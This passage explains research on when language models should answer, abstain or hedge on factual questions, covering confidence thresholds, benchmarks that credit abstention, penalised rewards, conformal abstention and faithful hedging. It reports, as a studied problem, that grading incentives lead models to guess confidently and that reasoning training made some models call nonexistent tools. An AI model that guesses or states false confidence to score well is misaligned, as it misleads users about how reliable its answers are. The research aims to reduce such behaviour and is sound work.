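These models are small by current standards, and larger ones seem to respond more. GPT-4o and the other models that Kumaran and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose. But Moon points out that GPT-4o abstained on 47 percent of the questions when the threshold was only 10 percent, even though a blind guess among the four options would have been right a quarter of the time. One of Moon's larger models, OLMo 2 32B, scored well above zero at a threshold of 0.75, so not all models fail under a stated rule.

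### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model does not apply the threshold t, a program can. Moon asked each of the 12 versions to answer every question, then measured P(True), the probability that version gave that its answer was right. A separate program used questions with known answers to rescale P(True), then released the answer only if the result exceeded t.

This system answered 46, 17 and 4 percent of the questions at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. Its coverage fell as the penalty for errors rose because raising a fixed cut-off can only remove answers. With a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer at threshold t, it scored about 18, 5 and 1 points per 100 questions. The models with the extra line in their prompts answered 7 to 9 percent of the questions at every threshold and scored about 5, 3 and −5. A system that answered exactly the questions it would get right would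 have scored about 47 at all three thresholds.

At 0.5, the external threshold scored higher mainly because it answered more questions. When Moon compared the two methods at the same coverage, the external estimate was not clearly better for choosing which questions to answer. At 0.75, the difference in scores was too small to be sure of.

The estimate also depended on the questions used for the rescaling. TriviaQA is a set of trivia questions, while PopQA includes many about obscure subjects. When Moon rescaled on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, the system was overconfident. It answered 29 percent of the questions at a threshold of 0.75 and scored below a system that always abstains. When Moon rescaled on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, the system was too cautious, which lowered its score less. Calibrating forecasts on one set of questions therefore did not guarantee good decisions on another,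 even for the same model.

### Benchmarks that credit abstention

A few benchmarks already reward abstention or measure it directly. AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets and includes questions that lack necessary information or rest on a false premise, so models should often decline to answer. Ravikumar reports its best-known result, that additional training for reasoning made models 24 percent worse at abstaining on average, even in subjects the training covered.

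The figure comes from only two pairs of models, but the incentive explanation predicts its direction. In this kind of training, a model typically works through a problem at length and earns a reward only if the final answer is right, so it earns nothing for pointing out that a problem cannot be solved. Ravikumar cites Yin and colleagues, who trained models on school mathematics problems and found that the models became more likely to call tools that did not exist. The problems involved no tools, so the habit of always producing something seems to have spread beyond mathematics.

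Reasoning training need not have this effect. Both models in the SimpleQA comparison reason before they answer, but one abstained on half the questions while the other almost never did. Something else about how OpenAI built them must explain the difference, and the reward could be part of it.

AA-Omniscience, an index that Jackson and colleagues at the company Artificial Analysis introduced in 2025, gives one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for an abstention. This is the threshold rule with t = 0.5. Ravikumar reports that only three of the first 36 models scored above zero, which means that the other 33 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. The result describes models from 2025 and also reflects the difficulty of the questions, since a model could judge its own knowledge well and still lose points if it guessed whenever its chances were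 slightly below one half.

Kalai and colleagues consider additions like these two benchmarks insufficient, because developers can report them beside accuracy scores that still reward guessing. Ravikumar agrees that the main leaderboards need to change, and proposes that they count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately and also report calibration. Ravikumar calls this reform necessary but not sufficient, and notes that developers have already narrowed the gap by training models for honesty.

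### Changing the reward in training

If binary rewards make models guess, a penalty for errors should make them guess less. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) report an early test of this. They trained three open models with reinforcement learning under two reward rules. Under the first, only a right answer earned a reward. Under the second, a right answer earned 1 − t, a wrong answer lost t and an abstention earned nothing. The table shows the average score per 100 questions under the second rule, at thresholds (t) of 0.6 and 0.8. NQ-Open is a set of questions that people typed into a search engine.

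| Model | TriviaQA: binary reward | TriviaQA: errors penalized | NQ-Open: binary reward | NQ-Open: errors penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | −13.6 | −0.4 | −18.6 | −0.4 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −37.1 | −3.4 | −49.8 | −4.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | −13.3 | +3.4 | −34.7 | −3.7 |

The penalty made a large difference in every case, which is good evidence that a reward can stop a model from guessing. But a model that learned to abstain on every question would score zero and show a similar improvement, and only one of the six scores with the penalty is above zero. The experiment is therefore much weaker evidence that a reward can teach a model which questions to answer.

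Terven and colleagues then compared two ways of making Qwen3-14B abstain more selectively. The first was further reinforcement learning, in four versions with three training runs each. In the second, they left the model unchanged and used a filter to choose which of its answers to show. The simplest filter used the model's own probability that its answer was true, rescaled on 500 questions with known answers. A more elaborate filter was a copy of the model trained on 8,000 examples to recognize right answers.

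The table gives averages over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which were not used in the reinforcement learning. The scores use the version of the rule in which a right answer earns 1 − t.

| Method | Coverage, TriviaQA | Attempted accuracy, TriviaQA | Score per 100, TriviaQA | Score per 100, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in the prompt | 79% | 57% | −14.1 | −27.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty follows the threshold | 28% | 78% | +0.9 | −2.3 |
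| Reinforcement learning, fixed penalty | 46% | 69% | −2.7 | −7.7 |
| Filter, original probabilities | 71% | 64% | −7.5 | −22.9 |
| Filter, rescaled probabilities | 20% | 77% | +2.4 | −3.1 |
| Trained selector | 31% | 86% | +4.2 | −1.2 |

Training the model to abstain made it far more careful, but the results varied too much between runs to show that any version of the reward was better than another. The filter with rescaled probabilities, which takes little compute, did at least as well on TriviaQA as the best average from reinforcement learning. The selector answered more questions than the filter and got more of them right.

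Rescaling improved the filter's calibration without changing the order of its scores. Its Brier score fell from 0.31 to 0.19 on TriviaQA, while its AUROC stayed at 0.78. The selector's advantage came from better discrimination, with an AUROC of 0.85. Terven and colleagues also gave the same 8,000 examples to a simpler program that could only rescale the original scores, and it did no better than the filter.

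On NQ-Open, every method scored below a system that always abstains. This is partly because the researchers counted an answer as wrong unless it exactly matched a listed one. They checked 150 replies and found 40 correct ones that the automatic grading had marked wrong. Correcting these left the selector's advantage on TriviaQA almost unchanged and brought its score on NQ-Open close to zero, but not above it.

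The reinforcement learning also did little to make the model follow the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced coverage on TriviaQA by about two percentage points, whether the training penalty had followed the stated threshold or stayed fixed.

Part of the difficulty is that this training samples several replies to a question and strengthens those that score higher than the others. At a threshold of 0.65, a right answer scores 0.35 and a wrong one scores -0.65. At 0.85, the scores are 0.15 and -0.85. Right and wrong answers differ by one point in both cases, so the threshold affects what the model learns only when at least one of the sampled replies is an abstention. A model that has almost stopped saying "I don't know" will rarely produce the abstentions it needs to learn from.

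Terven and colleagues used only about 500 questions per run, and they stress that their results do not rule out teaching abstention with reinforcement learning. TruthRL, an earlier method that also gives different scores to right answers, errors and abstentions, reported gains with other data and a language model as the grader. Moon summarizes several other attempts, with mixed results. In one, models that were each trained for a single error penalty did better than an external threshold when the penalty was high, but a single model that had to adapt to the stated penalty responded only weakly. In another, the model learned to abstain on every question.

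### Training on examples and rewarding confidence

Moon tried supervised training instead, which avoids the problem of missing samples because the developer writes the abstentions. The examples trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, based on a rescaled estimate of its chance of being right. After this training, the model answered 31 percent of the questions at 0.5 but only 17 percent at 0.3, a threshold not in the examples, where it should have answered more. With examples at four thresholds, the share it answered fell steadily as the threshold rose, from 64 percent at 0.3 to 27 percent at 0.5 and 5 percent at 0.75.

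The model's learned abstention was also fragile. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, the model trained on two thresholds went from answering 1 percent of the questions at the 0.75 threshold to answering more than 90 percent. A control model trained on another model's successes and failures chose which questions to answer about as well, which suggests that training taught OLMo 3 which questions are difficult in general and little about its own gaps. The same method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, though Moon ran it only once.

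A developer can also reward accurate confidence and leave abstention out of the training altogether, as people who think calibration needs only probabilities would prefer. Suppose the model states a confidence q with each answer. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error from the Brier score. If the answer's chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

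p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

The expected score is highest, at p², when the stated confidence q equals p, the chance that the answer is right. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the true chance that it is. A user can later apply any threshold to the stated confidence.

In practice, a model may learn to state a typical confidence level without learning to vary it between answers. Moon trained OLMo 3 to state the rescaled estimate as a percentage, using examples rather than a reward. In two of three runs, the resulting model stated 29 percent for about 99 percent of its answers. Its Brier score improved because the original model had stated near certainty almost every time, but the trained model was much like Dawid's forecaster who announces the same chance of rain every morning. At any threshold above 0.29, it would abstain on nearly everything.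 Qwen2.5-7B again did better, learning to use 14 different values.

### How much incentives explain

Base models already make errors before anyone scores their answers, so Kalai and colleagues do not claim that grading is the only cause of hallucination. They claim that post-training could remove these errors but does not, because the tests penalize abstention. In a talk on this work, co-author Santosh Vempala said that nothing in principle prevents post-training from reducing hallucinations to zero. A model could achieve this by always abstaining, but a useful model also has to recognize the questions it can answer.

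The SimpleQA figures suggest that OpenAI's newer model could do this to some extent. Gpt-5-thinking-mini attempted 48 percent of the questions and got 22 percent of all the questions right. If o4-mini had declined questions at random until it attempted only 48 percent, its accuracy would have fallen from 24 to about 12 percent. Unless gpt-5-thinking-mini knew a great deal more than o4-mini, it must have declined mostly questions it would have got wrong. It was still wrong on more than half of the questions it attempted, so abstaining more often had not solved the problem of deciding when to abstain.

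The training experiments suggest something similar. Penalties greatly reduced guessing, but the clearest improvement in choosing which questions to answer came from a selector that was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Incentives seem to explain much of why models seldom say "I don't know", but less of why they say it to the wrong questions. Kalai and colleagues note that choosing which questions to decline is harder for some models than for others. A model that knows no Māori can safely decline every question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to work out which questions it can answer.

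Besides binary grading, preference training also influences models' confidence. In this training, developers reward the replies that people or other models prefer. Moon compared models before and after it and found that overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by about nine percentage points, although accuracy hardly changed. Once Moon rescaled the probabilities, both calibration and AUROC were nearly the same as before the training. The training had inflated the models' confidence without destroying the information in it, using a reward that did not come directly from any benchmark score.

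The claim about leaderboards is the least tested part of the explanation, because nobody has yet changed the scoring of the main benchmarks and watched how developers respond. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini while those benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining, even though the model scored two points lower on SimpleQA accuracy than the older o4-mini. Developers can evidently accept slightly lower accuracy in exchange for far fewer errors, but it isn't known how many would accept a larger drop.

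## What abstaining costs, and whether a hedged answer is better

A model that abstains more often will withhold some right answers along with the wrong ones, unless its confidence separates the two perfectly. Some researchers therefore propose that models give doubtful answers with a hedge, such as "I think" or "probably".

### The curve that trades coverage against error

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 750 right. A developer releases the answers in order of the model's confidence, highest first. After each release, she calculates the share of released answers that are wrong. Plotting that share against coverage, the fraction of answers released so far, gives the coverage-error curve.

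With perfect discrimination, the first 750 answers released are all correct. At 90 percent coverage, 150 of the 900 released answers are wrong, or about 17 percent. With no discrimination, a quarter of the released answers are wrong at every level of coverage.

This curve depends only on the order of the answers, so forecast calibration has no effect on it. Rescaling the confidences can make them far more accurate without changing which answers come first. Calibration does help her choose a point on the curve. If the scores are well calibrated, she can set a cut-off of 75 percent and know roughly what it means. Otherwise, she has to find the right cut-off by trial and error.

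*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) discusses a partial exception. Temperature scaling, a common way to recalibrate a model, adjusts the probabilities of all the candidate answers to a question together, which can change how questions rank by confidence. Suppose the best answer to one question has 55 percent and its only rival has 45. The best answer to another has 60 percent, and its 40 rivals have 1 percent each. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of every probability and rescales the results to add up to one. The first answer now has 53 percent and the second has 16.

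When Rabanser and Papernot tested image classifiers, temperature scaling clearly improved calibration but hardly changed the curve. Averaging five separately trained networks, which reorders the answers, brought the curve closest to the ideal.

### The price of fewer errors

Yona and colleagues collected published AUROC values for factual questions and found that most lie between 0.70 and 0.85. One method, which measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies.

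To show how many right answers are lost at such AUROC values, they simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, with an AUROC of 0.71. They calibrated the scores almost perfectly, so poor calibration could not explain the result. Cutting the error rate from 25 to 5 percent meant discarding 52 percent of the right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was about 28 percent, and it fell below 5 percent only at 0.95 or higher.

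The 5 percent is a share of all questions, including the unanswered ones. The table restates the results for 1,000 questions.

| System | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 750 | 250 | 0 | 25% |
| Abstains, AUROC 0.71 | 360 | 50 | 590 | 12% |
| Abstains, AUROC 0.85 | 540 | 50 | 410 | 8% |
| Perfect discrimination | 750 | 0 | 250 | 0% |

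At an AUROC of 0.71, the system would have been right on 390 of the 590 questions it declined. A user might also take "5 percent errors" to mean that 5 percent of the answers she sees are wrong. To meet that stricter target with the simulation's score distributions, the system could answer only about 21 of the 1,000 questions. That number depends heavily on the assumed shape of the highest scores, and a real model that is almost always right about famous people would probably do better.

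When a model is wrong more often, abstaining loses fewer right answers for each error it removes. In the simulation, the cut-off removes 200 errors and 390 right answers. If the model had started with 750 wrong answers and 250 right ones, with the same overlap in scores, the same cut-off would have removed 600 errors and only 130 right answers.

Yona and colleagues conjecture that models lack the information to separate truth from error perfectly. They point out that probes trained to detect true statements often fail on new kinds of questions. Other researchers think that models do represent truth internally and that better probes will find it. The published AUROC values fit both views because they measure only what current methods achieve. For instance, GPT-4o's rescaled confidence reached an AUROC of 0.90 on Kumaran and colleagues' questions, where the model only had to choose among four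 options.

### Results on SimpleQA Verified

Real models show a similar trade-off. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut OpenAI's SimpleQA from 4,326 questions to 1,000 by removing near-duplicates and questions with disputed answers. The original had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. When they had a choice, they kept questions that three leading models had got wrong, so scores are lower than they would be on a random sample. The table shows six models from 2025, tested without web search.

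| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Attempted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 553 | 436 | 11 | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 509 | 437 | 54 | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 278 | 691 | 31 | 29% |
| o4-mini | 230 | 735 | 35 | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 192 | 163 | 645 | 54% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 173 | 231 | 596 | 43% |

No model in the study got more than 56 percent of its attempted questions right. On Yona and colleagues' chart, no model has both high accuracy and high attempted accuracy. They treat this as evidence of poor discrimination, but it is partly due to missing knowledge. Even with perfect discrimination, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not have answered more than 553 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4's results support their view better, because it declined nearly two-thirds of the questions and still got almost half of the rest wrong.

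Much of this doesn't show in the benchmark's main score, F1, which is the harmonic mean of accuracy and attempted accuracy. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have almost the same F1 score (28.3 and 28.2), but Flash gave 86 more right answers and 528 more wrong ones. If each right answer adds one point and each wrong answer subtracts one, Claude Opus 4 scores 29 and Flash scores −413.

Newer scores may be less informative about abstention. Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs the *SimpleQA Verified* benchmark itself and reports only accuracy. On 27 August 2026 it began adding an instruction that discourages models from abstaining, and it retired its earlier scores. This makes it easier to compare how many facts models can recall, but a model gets no credit for declining to answer when it should.

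### Choosing the coverage in advance

Conformal abstention lets a developer set the coverage before deployment. In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compute an uncertainty score for each of a model's replies to questions with known answers. With 999 such questions and a target coverage of 60 percent, the cut-off is the 600th lowest score. The system answers a new question only if the reply's score is at or below the cut-off. Otherwise, it says "I don't know".

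The chance that the system answers the new question is then between 60 and 60.1 percent. This holds for any model and any score without ties, provided that the new question is exchangeable with the 999, meaning that reordering all 1,000 questions would not change the probabilities. A question drawn at random from the same pool meets this condition.

Xu and colleagues also derive a lower bound on attempted accuracy:

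attempted accuracy ≥ (1 − β) / (1 − α + 1/(n + 1)) × c/n.

Here n is the number of questions with known answers, c is the number the model got right, and 1 − α is the target coverage. 1 − β is roughly the share of right answers at or below the cut-off. Suppose the model got 499 of the 999 questions right, and 450 of those right answers are at or below the cut-off. Then 1 − β is 450/500, and the bound is 0.9/0.601 × 499/999, or about 75 percent.

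This second guarantee is weaker than the first. The derivation treats c/n as the model's true accuracy, but c/n is an estimate that, with 999 questions, could easily be off by three percentage points. The developer also chooses only the coverage, so if the score is poor at separating correct answers from wrong ones, the accuracy the method guarantees will be low.

Neither guarantee holds if the questions change. A developer who sets the cut-off using trivia questions has no guarantee when users ask about local officials. Rabanser and Papernot found that the curve moved further from the ideal as they corrupted images more severely, and when cancer scans came from a different hospital.

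Xu and colleagues tested coverage levels from 10 to 90 percent on six sets of questions. Their score combines the model's probabilities with measurements of how strongly the layers thought to store facts alter its internal activity. It gave the highest average attempted accuracy, 75 percent, though they do not tie that figure to one level of coverage. For Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, their score's AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.86, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for a simpler score based only on the probabilities.

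This improves discrimination, but the gain came from training the score on examples from the same question sets as the test. The result is also close to the range that Yona and colleagues report. When the researchers gave the rival methods the same extra training, many did worse, probably because each supplied only a single number, which added little new information for the training to use.

### Hedging as an alternative

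Yona and colleagues suggest that developers aim to eliminate confident errors and accept hedged ones. On this view, "I think it was 12 May, but I'm not sure" gives the user a hypothesis to check, even if the date is wrong. Their goal, which they call faithful uncertainty, is for the confidence in a model's wording to match how stable its answer is.

They measure stability by asking the same question many times. Suppose a model gives 12 May as the birthday of Helen Marsh, the invented mayor, in six of ten attempts and other dates in the rest. Its confidence in 12 May is 0.6. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would assign to the answer from the wording alone. Faithfulness is one minus the gap between confidence and decisiveness. A flat "She was born on 12 May" has a decisiveness close to 1, so its faithfulness is about 0.6. A hedge that readers took to mean 60 percent would have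 a faithfulness of 1.

Forecast calibration compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right, while faithfulness compares its wording with how much its answers vary when the same question is repeated. A model that attaches "60 percent sure" to every answer is calibrated if 60 percent of its answers are right, but it is not faithful if some of its answers never change and others change at every attempt. Yona and colleagues consider faithfulness the more achievable goal because a model can, in principle, detect an unstable answer without access to the truth.

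One objection to faithful wording is that it does not flag errors a model makes consistently. If a hundred websites copied a wrong birthday from one obituary, a model might repeat that date every time, and faithful wording would present it as a fact. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and accept that only better knowledge can remove them. These errors may be the most harmful, because a confident tone gives users no reason to check.

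Hedging doesn't improve discrimination either. Suppose the simulated system with an AUROC of 0.71 hedged the 590 doubtful answers instead of withholding them. A reader who ignored the hedges would accept all 250 errors, as if the system never abstained. A reader who dismissed every hedged answer would keep 360 right answers, the same as if the system had abstained. Hedging is better than always answering or abstaining only for readers who check the doubtful answers or give them less weight.

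### Whether models can hedge and readers can tell

Current models do not hedge very faithfully. Yona, Aharoni and Geva introduced a score in 2024 that averages faithfulness evenly over all levels of confidence. Leading models typically get between 0.5 and 0.7, and a model that always sounded certain would get 0.5. A model that made every answer sound 50% certain would score higher, at 0.75, even though its wording would not show which answers were stable. Evaluators therefore also need to check that the wording varies with confidence.

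Yona and colleagues cite promising results from special prompts, further training and direct changes to a model's internal activity. They also say training is difficult because the examples are fixed, while the right hedge depends on what the model can recall at that point in training. Training a model to say "I'm not sure" about a fact it has learned teaches it false doubt. A model could also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a name is rare, and appear faithful without using its own confidence.

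There is less evidence about readers. The decisiveness score relies on a language model to judge how a reader would interpret the words, so it cannot show whether people interpret them that way. In support of hedging, Yona and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues on how phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." affect how much people rely on and trust a model. But they acknowledge that their proposal depends on users expecting hedges and knowing how to interpret them. One reader might take "probably" to mean 55 percent and another 90 percent, and then no single wording would convey the model's confidence faithfully to both. Stating a number would reduce this problem.

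Benchmarks also give developers little reason to make models hedge. Under the grading instructions that Haas and colleagues use, a hedged answer that commits to the wrong name counts as wrong, just as an unhedged one would. A reply that lists several candidates without choosing one counts as not attempted.

### The same comparison for a curated store

A curated store keeps errors low by leaving most questions unanswered. True Knowledge could answer about 17 percent of everyday questions. Nobody reported how many of those answers were right, but if 99 percent were, which is the estimated accuracy of the facts in Freebase, the store would answer 168 of 1,000 questions correctly and 2 wrongly, and return "unknown" for the other 830.

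The table compares this store with the simulated model under the rule that deducts points for wrong answers. The comparison is only illustrative because the two sets of figures come from different questions.

| System | Right | Wrong | Score: wrong costs 1 | Score: wrong costs 3 | Score: wrong costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, answers everything | 750 | 250 | 500 | 0 | −1,500 |
| Model, abstains (AUROC 0.71) | 360 | 50 | 310 | 210 | −90 |
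| Store | 168 | 2 | 166 | 162 | 150 |

Answering every question is best when an error does less than about twice as much harm as a right answer does good. The abstaining model is best when an error does between about two and four times as much harm, and the store is best above that. A developer could move these boundaries by changing the abstaining model's cut-off.

The store abstains only when it has no answer, whereas the model withholds 390 right answers it could have given. The store's editors can raise coverage only by adding entries, which brings a similar trade-off. If they added 300 answers from a source that is 90 percent reliable, the store would give 438 right answers and 32 wrong ones. With a penalty of nine points per error, its score would stay at 150.

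### Which balance suits which use

A pharmacist checking whether two drugs interact is better served by a curated source that often returns "unknown", because a wrong "no" can do serious harm and she can usually consult a reference book or a colleague. The same applies to the shop's gluten-free list.

A historian looking for leads has the opposite needs. She will check every date before she publishes it, so a wrong suggestion wastes only a few minutes, but she might miss a discovery if the model withholds a suggestion. Hedged answers therefore suit her much better than a model that abstains whenever it is unsure. Someone who asks a chatbot a casual question and is unlikely to check the reply falls between these cases, and a hedge helps that person only if it is clear enough to change what they do.

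A verbal hedge is useless when a program uses the answer, for example to fill in a customer's record, and nobody reads it. The program needs either a calibrated number to compare with a threshold or an explicit "unknown" that sends the case to a member of staff.

A system loses much less by abstaining when it can look for the answer elsewhere. Haas and colleagues report that models score almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified once they can use tools such as web search. Yona and colleagues argue that a model still needs to detect its own uncertainty, because otherwise it will search when it doesn't need to or fail to search when it should. If the simulated model searched only for the 590 answers it was unsure of, it would skip 410 of 1,000 searches but leave its 50 confident errors unchecked.
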